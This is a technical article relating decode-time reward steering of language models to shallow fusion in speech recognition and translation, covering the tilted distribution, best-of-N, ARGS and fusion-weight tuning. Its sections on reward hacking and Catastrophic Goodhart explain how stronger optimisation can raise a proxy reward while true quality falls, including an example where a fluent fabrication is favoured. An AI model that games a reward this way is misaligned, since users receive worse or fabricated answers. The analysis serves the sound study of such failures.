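# Weighting reward against prior at decode time: lessons from shallow fusion in speech recognition and translation

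## What is combined when a language model is steered at decode time?

Decode-time steering changes what a language model writes without changing the model itself. A language model scores text by assigning it probabilities. While the model generates an answer, the surrounding software adds a second score, multiplied by a weight, to the model's own and uses the total to choose words. In work on AI alignment, the second score usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that estimates how much people would like an answer.

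Speech recognition and machine translation have long combined scores in much the same way. A speech recogniser may add a language model's score to its own score for the sound, and engineers in both fields learned from practice how such sums go wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether those lessons carry over to steering by reward. Applying them there is therefore an inference from similar formulas and results, and its strength depends first on which quantities the formulas add.

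### Scoring a text and choosing one

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so programs add logarithms instead:

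log π_ref(y | x) = sum over t of log π_ref(token t | x, tokens before t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is the language model before a reward is added. Its distribution over answers is the prior. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Each additional token adds a log-probability of at most zero, so length alone tends to make long answers score below short ones.

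Decoding turns these probabilities into text. No program can compare every possible text. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10^51 strings of just ten tokens. Sampling avoids the comparison by drawing each token at random according to its probability until a special end token comes up. Over many runs, each answer's frequency approaches its probability under the model.

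Greedy search takes the most likely token at every step, and it can miss a more probable text. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while another opening word has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy search chooses the first word and produces a text with probability 0.18, although the other text has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. At each step, the program extends every partial text it holds by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the best, called the beam size. Texts that reach the end token become finished candidates, and the program outputs the one with the highest score. The beam size is between 1 and about 100 in end-to-end speech recognisers.

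Speech recognition and translation systems have mostly used beam search, which looks for the single highest-scoring output. Chat models mostly use sampling, which draws outputs in proportion to their probability.

### From the noisy channel to shallow fusion

Statistical speech recognition began from the picture of a noisy channel: a speaker has a sentence in mind, and all that arrives at the other end is sound. Write x for the sound and y for a candidate sentence. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, recount how the field used Bayes' rule to split the problem:

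p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

The acoustic model gives p(x | y), the probability of the sound x given the words y. The language model gives p(y), the probability of those words before the sound is considered. The denominator, p(x), is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it. "Their" and "there" sound alike, so an acoustic model cannot separate them, but a language model usually can by using the neighbouring words.

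Statistical machine translation used the same split, with a foreign sentence in place of the sound. Pairs of translated sentences are scarce and plain text in the target language is plentiful, so the split let each model learn from the data that suited it. *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation* (Gulcehre, Firat and colleagues, 2015) explains that in practice the systems departed from Bayes' rule by adding up many weighted features, including the language model. Engineers usually chose the weights to maximise an automatic metric such as BLEU. BLEU scores a translation, commonly from 0 to 100, by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation, with a deduction for output that is too short.

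Neural networks then began to compute p(y | x) directly, from sound or source sentence to text, which left no obvious place for a separate language model. Yet text on its own typically remained orders of magnitude more abundant than transcribed speech, as McDermott and colleagues note. Gulcehre and colleagues put the language model back at decoding time. At each step of a beam search, their translation network produces candidate next words, and the program adds to each candidate's score the language model's log-probability for that word, times a weight. They called this shallow fusion, in contrast to deep fusion, which joins the internal states of the two networks and needs further training. Fusion improved on a purely neural system by 0.39 BLEU for Czech–English and 0.47 for German–English.

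The name was new but the practice was not. Gulcehre and colleagues themselves compare it to the decoder of an ordinary statistical system, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) places it in the same tradition. Later work often added a term for length, which gives the form now familiar in speech recognition:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ log p_LM(y) + γ|y|

Here p_LM is the separate language model, λ is the fusion weight, |y| is the number of tokens and γ is the length reward, a constant added for each token. Both logarithms fall as the text grows, and a larger λ makes the score drop more with each extra token. The length reward offsets part of that drop. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the sum has "no claim to direct interpretability according to probability theory", and engineers set λ and γ by trying values on held-out data. For the translation systems in *NVIDIA NeMo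 Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021), a λ between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. McDermott and colleagues chose a λ of 0.3 and a γ of 0.6 for one of their recognisers.

Speech engineers judge the outcome by word error rate (WER), the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted as a percentage of the words in the reference transcript. McDermott and colleagues trained a recogniser on YouTube audio and tested it on spoken search queries, where its WER was 17.5%. Shallow fusion with a language model of search queries reduced that to 14.5%. Substitutions fell from 9.6% to 5.8%, but deletions rose from 3.9% to 4.6%. The gain can be larger when there are many rare words. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a language model cut the WER from 20.3% to 13.7% on 103,000 synthetic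 utterances, each with a name inserted.

### Reward models and the tilted distribution

In reward steering the language model supplies the first term of the sum, and the added term comes from a network that has learned from human choices. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r(x, y). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the training, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

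P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

A one-point gap between two answers corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller picks the higher-scored one, and a two-point gap to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the pairs, where a is the answer the labeller chose, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every answer would not change them, and the reward has no natural zero.

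Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to retrain the language model. The aim is a new distribution π over answers that earns a high reward without straying far from the prior. The KL divergence measures the straying:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over y of π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π moves probability onto answers that are rare under the prior. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. RLHF then maximises

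average of r(x, y) under π − (1/w) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where w is the reward weight. Many papers write β for 1/w. The penalty has a clear purpose: Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, warn that a decoder which maximises reward alone can concentrate on unnatural text that has a high reward and a very low probability under the prior.

The best π has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Both parts of the objective are averages over answers drawn from π, so they merge into one average. Multiplying by −w turns the task into minimising the average of

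log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − w · r(x, y)

Because w · r equals log exp(w · r), the reward can move inside the logarithm, into the denominator:

log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(w · r(x, y)))]

That denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all answers. Let Z(x) be its actual sum, and define

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(w · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_w) − log Z(x). Nothing about π can change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The minimum is therefore at π = π_w. This is the tilted distribution: the prior, multiplied by exp(w · r) and renormalised. In logarithms it becomes

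log π_w(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + w · r(x, y) − log Z(x)

For a given prompt, the last term is the same for every answer, so the ranking of answers depends only on a log-probability plus a weighted reward. Shallow fusion also adds a weighted second score to a log-probability, but that score is another log-probability rather than a reward.

### Approximating the tilted distribution

RLHF moves the model's parameters towards the tilted distribution. Decode-time methods leave the parameters frozen and try to get the same effect during generation, so *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward guidance as an inference-time analogue of RLHF. Exact sampling is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that sampling even the next token exactly would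 require a sum over all the ways the text could continue. Practitioners therefore use approximations.

Best-of-N draws N answers from the prior, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no weight w, but increasing N has a similar effect to increasing w. Soft best-of-N also draws N answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(w · r). At w = 0 this is the same as an ordinary draw from the prior, and as w grows without limit it approaches best-of-N. With w fixed, a larger N brings the result closer to the tilted distribution.

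Reward-guided decoding acts while the text is still growing. In the token-level rule that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give, each possible next token has the score

log π_ref(token | x, text so far) + w · r(x, text so far with that token)

and the program samples the next token in proportion to the exponential of this score. The method needs a reward for unfinished text, and it does not in general reproduce the tilted distribution over whole answers.

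Wang and colleagues work with larger blocks. Their program starts from a complete answer, cuts it at a random block boundary and lets the model rewrite everything after the cut. The program keeps the new version if its reward is higher, and keeps it with probability exp(−w · d) if its reward is lower by d. This method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no post-training, from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

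### Three answers and a change of weight

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At w = 1, the tilt multiplies the priors by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| Reward weight w | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from prior (nats) |
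|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

At w = 4, the model produces C in 95% of runs, compared with 10% under the prior alone. Best-of-N returns C whenever at least one draw is C, which happens in 34% of runs with four draws and 95% with 28.

How suddenly the output changes as w increases depends on the decoding procedure. If a program samples, raising w from 1 to 1.2 only raises the probability of C from 0.34 to 0.41. If it returns the top-scoring answer, the same increase switches its output from B to C. At w = 1 the scores log π_ref + w · r are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, and at w = 1.2 they are −0.51, 0.00 and 0.10. The switch happens at w = log 3, or about 1.10. Above that weight, the program always returns C, which has the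 lowest prior probability of the three.

This is an improvement if C's reward reflects its quality. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, the score a method optimises, from the true reward, the quality that score is meant to represent. Reward hacking occurs when stronger optimisation keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Their definition for decode time also requires the KL divergence to keep rising, and the hacking threshold is the setting beyond which the true reward declines. They prove that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-N, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as optimisation grows stronger.

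The three answers can show such a turn if C is a fluent fabrication with a true reward of 0 and the reward model is right about A and B. The average true reward then equals the probability of B. It starts at 0.30 under the prior, peaks at 0.38 when w is about 0.9, and falls to 0.05 by w = 4, while the average proxy reward keeps rising, from 0.50 to 1.94.

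## How closely does reward-guided decoding match shallow fusion?

Without the length reward, the two scores have the same shape:

shallow fusion: log p(y | x) + λ · log p_LM(y)

reward steering: log π_ref(y | x) + w · r(x, y)

Reward-guided decoding and shallow fusion both add a weighted correction to a log-probability. The network that supplies that log-probability usually also determines which candidates are considered. In Gulcehre and colleagues' decoder, the language model rescores only the few continuations that the translation network ranks highest. Reward-guided decoders such as ARGS also apply the reward model to a short list of next tokens. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses ARGS as a baseline, with a list of ten tokens.

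| | Shallow fusion | Reward steering |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | Recogniser or translator, given the sound or source sentence | Language model, given the prompt |
| Weighted addition | Language model, given only the text | Reward model, given the prompt and the answer |
| Training data for the addition | Ordinary text | Human choices between answers |
| Effect of a larger weight | More common wording | Higher reward |

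The language model is the second term in shallow fusion and the first in reward-guided decoding, so a larger λ increases its influence on the output, while a larger w reduces it. Dividing the noisy-channel score log p(x | y) + λ log p(y) by λ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives log p(y) + (1/λ) log p(x | y), so w corresponds to 1/λ. Fluent text that ignores the evidence is therefore a symptom of too large a λ in speech recognition and too small a w in reward-guided decoding.

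In some speech recognition systems, the added score is the one that checks the output against the input. Lei and colleagues added a weighted acoustic score, which measures how well the sound fits a candidate text, to a recogniser that already had a language model. WER on spoken assistant queries fell from 3.63% to 3.11%. Their program computes the acoustic score only for finished candidates, much as best-of-N does with a reward. This method has the same formula as the usual fusion with a language model, but its function is closer to reward steering.

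### A reward made of token probabilities

The match becomes exact for one kind of reward. Xu and colleagues train what they call an autoregressive reward model, whose reward for an answer is a sum of token log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = sum over t of log π_r(token t | x, tokens before t)

Here π_r has the architecture of an ordinary language model but learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Putting this reward into the steering formula gives log π_ref(y | x) + w · log π_r(y | x), which is shallow fusion with two language models. At each step the program multiplies each token's π_ref probability by its π_r probability raised to the power w, renormalises and samples. When GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts, this method won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. Against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains the language model itself on the preference pairs,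 it won 48% and lost 45%.

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability loses no generality in principle. For any reward r, we can subtract the logarithm of the sum of exp(r(x, z)) over all answers z to the prompt x. This sum must be finite, which a limit on answer length guarantees. The exponentials of the new rewards sum to one, so the new reward is a log-probability. It is equivalent to r because the subtracted amount is the same for every answer to the prompt. Xu and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one such log-probability.

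Later systems have kept the definition. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) use it to steer by several preferences at once. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a reward to a model that answers questions about images and takes the top-scoring token at every step, which is effectively greedy shallow fusion, though under another name.

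Other methods build the reward from a difference between two log-probabilities. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) uses a token's log-probability after DPO training minus its log-probability before. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2025) runs one model with and without a written principle in the prompt, and needs no trained reward model. Both methods subtract a prior, as some speech systems do.

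For all these methods, any result about fusion that follows from the algebra alone also holds for steering. Observations that depend on how people trained, searched or tested the older systems may not carry over, so they need to be checked separately.

### The top output or a random draw

A fusion system searches for the single output with the highest total, whereas a tilted distribution is meant to be sampled from. The search result depends only on the ratio of the two weights, but the sampling probabilities also depend on their overall size. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the probabilities at w = 1 were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Doubling both the log-probability and the weighted reward changes them to 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35, while a search would still return B.

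Some faults of fusion appear only when an odd text has the highest total score. A sampler produces such a text only in proportion to its probability, so these faults should strongly affect methods that take the top token, such as Chen and colleagues' method, but only weakly affect sampling. Best-of-N falls in between because it takes a maximum only at its last step.

Either procedure can choose the wrong output when the prior outweighs the evidence. Berdoz and colleagues point out that the tilted distribution can favour the worse of two answers even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The log-odds between the answers under this distribution are their log-odds under the prior plus w times the difference in reward. If the prior makes the worse answer 100 times as probable, the better one needs a reward more than 4.6 points higher to be favoured at w = 1. A speech recogniser makes the same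 mistake when it outputs a common phrase instead of the words the speaker used.

Berdoz and colleagues respond by leaving the prior out of the sum and choosing the token with the highest log-ratio. On its own, this rule produces degenerate text, because words that grammar requires are probable both before and after training and so have a small ratio, while a token that was almost impossible before training can get a huge ratio from a tiny increase. They therefore consider only tokens whose probability after training is at least a set fraction of that of the most likely token.

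### Scale, ceiling and a free constant

In shallow fusion, adding the language model's score can never raise a candidate's total, because a log-probability is never above zero. A candidate gains on a rival only when the rival loses more. If an ordinary sentence has a log-probability of −30 under the language model and λ is 0.3, the sentence loses 9 nats, so no other text can gain more than 9 nats on it through fusion. A reward may have no upper limit, so one absurd answer with a reward of 500 can beat every other candidate.

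Rewriting the reward as a log-probability does not restore the protection, because the absurd answer would then score near zero and all the others near −500. A speech system is protected because its language model, trained on ordinary sentences, gives them moderate log-probabilities. This is an inference from the formulas, and it suggests that a single bad score can do more damage in steering than experience with fusion would indicate.

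Rewards also come in arbitrary units. Xu and colleagues multiplied their log-probabilities by 0.05 in the training loss for one model, so a one-point gap on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to 20 nats of log π_r, and a weight of 1 on the log-probability is the same as a weight of 20 on the Bradley–Terry reward. They also found that ARGS, which had run with a weight of 1.5 in one experiment, produced gibberish at that weight in another with a different reward model and longer answers. The largest weight that avoided gibberish was 0.4. They suspect the gibberish arose because a reward model meant for whole answers was scoring unfinished ones, so units may not be the full explanation. A weight from speech recognition doesn't help in choosing w, but the practice of retuning the weight for each system still applies.

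A reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so it may also include an arbitrary constant that varies by prompt. This constant doesn't affect the probabilities of finished answers, because it cancels when we divide by Z(x). But a reward of 5 may not mean the same thing on two different prompts, so there is no firm basis for accepting every answer above a fixed reward.

The constant can also do harm inside a beam search. If the search adds a reward at every token and compares texts of different lengths, raising each reward by c adds w · c per token to a text's score, exactly as a length reward of γ = w · c would. Two reward models that rank finished answers identically could then lead to answers of different lengths. This effect follows from the fusion formula, but none of these experiments isolates it.

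### Checking the result

Speech engineers can count a recogniser's errors against human transcripts. Lei and colleagues tested their recognisers on 49,000 annotated assistant queries and 23,000 annotated dictated sentences, and an excessive weight raises the word error rate (WER) on these sets. The transcripts don't depend on the scores in the sum, so optimising the sum cannot make a wrong word count as right.

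An open-ended answer has no reference of this kind, so researchers usually judge it with another model. Berdoz and colleagues train one reward model on all their training preferences to measure quality, and a second on a tenth of them to pick answers in best-of-N. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4, and their ranking of methods changed with the comparison. Best-of-16 did better than their own method when the opponent was GPT-4's long answers and the metric corrected for length, but their method won direct comparisons at every model size, with or without the correction. The lesson to tune on held-out data still applies to steering, but the held-out score may share faults with the reward. This difference from speech mostly disappears where answers can be checked, as in mathematics.

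### A reward that is wrong about quality

The language model in a fusion system is trained to estimate how common a text is, not whether a transcript is correct. A reward model is trained to estimate quality, so its errors are about what the engineer wants, and a strong optimiser will favour answers that the reward model overrates. Translation systems that decode towards a learned quality metric are a closer precedent for reward-guided decoding than shallow fusion is.

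Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the steered distribution near the prior with a KL penalty may not contain the damage. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the outcome depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that this probability multiplied by exp(a · t) grows without limit as t increases, for any positive a.

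Suppose true reward is light-tailed, but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the prior. Then, for any target and any KL budget above zero, some distribution has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence within the budget. As the budget shrinks towards zero, the true reward of such distributions approaches a value no higher than the prior's. The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto answers with a proxy reward above t, which raises the average by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the log of one over those answers' prior probability. For a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

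To see the difference numerically, suppose the prior's chance of an error above t is either 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or exp(−t), which is not. In each row below, the steered distribution raises that chance to 10/t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more.

| Threshold t | Chance after steering | KL with tail 1/t³ (nats) | KL with tail exp(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
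| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the error is unrelated to true quality, the answers above the threshold are no better than average, and the ten points reflect no improvement in quality. Such a policy is also hard to notice because, as the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* observes, it behaves like the original model nearly all the time and rarely produces an answer with an extreme reward.

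With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z(x) is infinite at every positive w, so the tilted distribution does not exist. In practice, a context window allows only finitely many answers, so every reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over the range that occurs.

They prove that bad policies exist, not that training or decoding will find them, and they think reward and KL would more likely both grow. The reward models they tested also looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would increase KL by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests covered only two models,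 both from 2024 or earlier, and the search could have missed more exploitable sequences.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. In the last row of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18 nats, while the KL is 0.0003. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of tails that includes moderately heavy ones. In their training experiments, rewards were less inflated than with KL.

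For the same family, Zhang and colleagues show that the reward from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. The family excludes tails like 1/t³, for which the largest of N rewards grows roughly as the cube root of N. Even with such tails, best-of-N can return an answer at most N times as often as the prior would, which limits how much error it can exploit. The policy in the last row has to make an answer ten trillion times as likely as the prior does. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends capping the odds of any action, as best-of-N does. But the cap does not make the selection informative about true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the proxy reward required to keep an answer rises, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the prior's average.

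Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also recommend caution when rewards have heavy tails, but by a heavy tail they mean that many answers score near the maximum of a reward bounded between 0 and 1. Their method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and selects less aggressively when it is heavier. A bounded reward rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, so the two results neither support nor contradict each other.

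Rewards that match shallow fusion exactly also avoid the heavy-tail failure. A reward that is a sum of token log-probabilities is at most zero. A log-ratio reward can be positive, but if its denominator is the prior, an answer sampled from the prior has at most an exp(−x) chance of scoring above x nats, so the tail is light.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimisation will raise true reward if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers. For middling answers, its error is random and has a wider spread than true reward. Nearly all answers with an extremely high proxy reward are then middling ones with a large positive error, so their average true reward falls back to that of the prior. Earlier experiments had found that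 true reward fell under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence caused the fall, rather than heavy tails.

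## How much does a wrong weight cost, and does the best weight stay put?

Engineers set λ and w by trial, so it matters how far off these values can be before the output gets worse. McDermott and colleagues measured this for speech by recording WER over a grid of fusion weights and length rewards.

They used the recogniser described earlier, which was trained on about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio. They added a language model trained on the text of 21 million spoken search queries. Its perplexity on query text was 11.1, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11.1 equally likely tokens. A model of the same size trained on YouTube transcripts had a perplexity of 36.5. They tuned the weights on a development set of about 7,500 queries, or 33,000 words, and kept a similar set for the final test.

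Without a language model, the development WER was 18.0% at the best γ. Shallow fusion gave these WERs, in per cent:

| γ | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.20 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.40 | λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15.84 | 15.05 | 14.83 | 14.97 | 15.07 | 15.84 | 16.81 |
| 0.50 | 16.53 | 15.33 | 14.88 | 14.84 | 15.05 | 15.42 | 16.56 |
| 0.60 | 17.21 | 15.80 | 15.14 | 14.83 | 14.92 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
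| 0.70 | 17.84 | 16.40 | 15.38 | 14.96 | 14.87 | 15.27 | 15.96 |

One hundredth of a point is about three words in this set, so WER is practically level from λ = 0.25 to 0.35 if γ is chosen to suit the weight. Outside that range, WER rises quickly. With γ held at 0.40, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.45 loses about three-fifths of the gain from fusion. Every setting in the grid still gives a lower WER than the recogniser alone, but the grid ends at λ = 0.45 and a larger weight could do worse.

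The two settings have to be tuned together. Increasing γ from 0.40 to 0.70 raises WER by two points at λ = 0.15 but lowers it by 0.85 at λ = 0.45. Tuning λ alone would give λ = 0.25 with γ fixed at 0.40, and λ = 0.35 with γ fixed at 0.70. The perplexity of 11.1 roughly explains this. It corresponds to an average log-probability of −2.4 nats per token, so each extra 0.1 of λ lowers a typical token's score by about 0.24 nats. Unless γ offsets this, the search favours shorter transcripts and deletes words.

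### Subtracting the old prior

The recogniser has already absorbed the wording of its YouTube transcripts. McDermott and colleagues therefore proposed the density ratio method, which adds the language model of search queries and subtracts one of YouTube transcripts:

log p(y | x) + λ_search · log p_search(y) − λ_YouTube · log p_YouTube(y) + γ|y|

With the two weights equal, WER fell to 13.09% at λ = 0.5 and stayed below 14% from λ = 0.4 to 0.7 at all four values of γ tested. The best γ stayed between −0.40 and −0.20 for λ from 0 to 1, probably because the subtracted term offsets the added term's effect on length.

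With a suitable γ, shallow fusion stays within one point of its best WER from λ = 0.20 to 0.40, and the density ratio method does so from 0.30 to 0.80. How much more forgiving the density ratio method is depends on how the ranges are compared. The difference between its highest and lowest weights is two and a half times that of shallow fusion, but the ratio of highest to lowest is closer, at 2.7 for density ratio and 2.0 for shallow fusion.

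The tolerance also disappears if only one of the weights changes. When McDermott and colleagues varied them separately, the best development WER was 12.63%, with 0.50 on the search model and 0.40 on the YouTube model. Weights of 0.70 and 0.60 were almost as good, at 12.83%, but lowering the search weight alone from 0.50 to 0.35 raised WER to 14.78%. In this system, the difference between the weights needs much more careful tuning than their common size.

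### When the recogniser learns more

McDermott and colleagues then trained the recogniser further on increasing amounts of voice search audio and retuned the weights each time. These are WERs on the final test set, with equal weights for the density ratio method:

| Voice search audio (hours) | No language model | Shallow fusion | Its λ | Its γ | Density ratio | Its λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
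| 0 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 13.0% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10.4% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.5% | 0.3 |
| 21,000 | 7.8% | 7.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.4% | 0.1 |

The best λ for shallow fusion fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as the recogniser's training data grew to 21,000 hours. By then the recogniser had trained on the same queries as the language model, so the language model could add little. A weight tuned on the original recogniser would have been three times the best value for the final one.

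Careful tuning cannot produce a gain where the language model has little useful information to add. Cabrera, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Language Model Fusion for Streaming End to End Speech Recognition*, worked on Norwegian, Greek and Sinhala. They warn that shallow fusion is sensitive to λ and to the penalty on the recogniser's "blank" symbol, which stands for no output and so affects length much as γ does. They tuned both on the test sets, which favours fusion, yet the largest improvement in WER was from 24.5% to 24.2%, in Norwegian. Training the recogniser together with the language model lowered the Norwegian WER to 22.4%.

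### Why the weight is not one

Bayes' rule multiplies p(x | y) by p(y) and raises neither to a power, so in logarithms both weights are one. The density ratio method is derived from the same rule and also has weights of one. At that setting, WER on the development set was between 16.3% and 16.5%, more than three points worse than at 0.5. The derivation assumes that all its probabilities are accurate, and in practice they are not.

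In older recognisers the best weight was far above one. Wegmann and Gillick (2010) report in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* that for many years they used a language model weight of 16 on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. Their acoustic model takes a snapshot of the sound, called a frame, every 10 milliseconds. It multiplies the probabilities of the frames as if each frame were independent of its neighbours once the speech sound is known, but neighbouring frames are much alike. If one frame favours "b" over "p" by two to one and the next four are near copies, multiplying gives odds of 32 to one, although the five frames carry little more evidence than the first alone. A large weight on the language model compensates for this overcounting.

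Wegmann and Gillick discovered the size of the effect through a mistake. They had generated artificial speech from the acoustic model, so that all its assumptions held, and were surprised that further training kept reducing the errors. The cause was the weight of 16, which they had carried over from real speech. Changing it to one lowered the WER on artificial speech from 2.0% to 0.2%. The further training had been compensating for the wrong weight through many small changes to the acoustic model.

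WER on real speech was 18%, but real speech also breaks the model's other assumptions. To isolate the effect of the independence assumption, Wegmann and Gillick rebuilt the test recordings by replacing each frame with a random real frame that the model had assigned to the same part of a speech sound. The new frames broke the other assumptions as badly as before but no longer depended on their neighbours, and WER fell to about 0.5%.

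van Leeuwen and van Doremalen (2016), in *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured the overconfidence in a recogniser with a neural acoustic model. For each speech sound they combined the log-likelihoods of its frames and looked for the multiplier that made the resulting probabilities most accurate. When they summed the frames, the best multiplier was 0.16, or about one-sixth. When they averaged them, it was between 1.02 and 1.07. The scores of single frames were well calibrated, so most of the overconfidence came from adding them up.

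They also list rival explanations. The acoustic features may have too many dimensions, 39 where perhaps ten would do, which would inflate the likelihoods. Or two models built from different sources of knowledge may need separate scales. They find the dependence between frames the most convincing reason, and so does *Finding consensus in speech recognition*. A program that wants only the best transcript can either multiply the language model's score or divide the acoustic score, with the same result. But for a program that needs probabilities, as sampling does, that paper found it best to keep the language model's weight at one and divide the acoustic score. In the tilted distribution, the prior likewise keeps a weight of one, and w has to correct any error in the scale of the reward.

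End-to-end recognisers score tokens instead of adding up scores for independent frames, so a λ below one needs other explanations. One is that the recogniser already contains a prior over text. Another is mismatched data, because the density ratio derivation assumes that the same words sound alike on YouTube and in voice search. McDermott and colleagues also suspect that the recogniser's prior is more limited than the language model they subtract, so subtracting that model at full weight would remove too much.

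A reward model gives one number for a text, so it has no frames to overcount, but it can still be overconfident because its scores contain errors. Suppose true reward varies across the answers to a prompt with variance s², the reward model adds an independent error with variance σ², and both are normally distributed. The best estimate of an answer's true reward is a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the way from the average to its score. If w is the right weight for a perfect reward, the right weight for the noisy one is w · s²/(s² + σ²), which is half as large when the variances are equal. This suggests that a less accurate reward model should have a smaller weight even if its scores are in the same units. The formula is textbook statistics, not a finding about decoding, and it fails for the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

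### ARGS and its weight sweep

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, published one of the simplest methods for steering token by token. To write each token, the program:

1. takes the k tokens that the language model ranks highest;
2. appends each one to the text so far and has the reward model score the result;
3. adds w times that reward to the language model's own score for the token;
4. keeps the token with the highest total, or samples among the k in proportion to the exponential of the total.

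It repeats this until the answer reaches the desired length. With k = 10 and a 2.7-billion-parameter model, generation took 1.9 times as long as ordinary greedy search.

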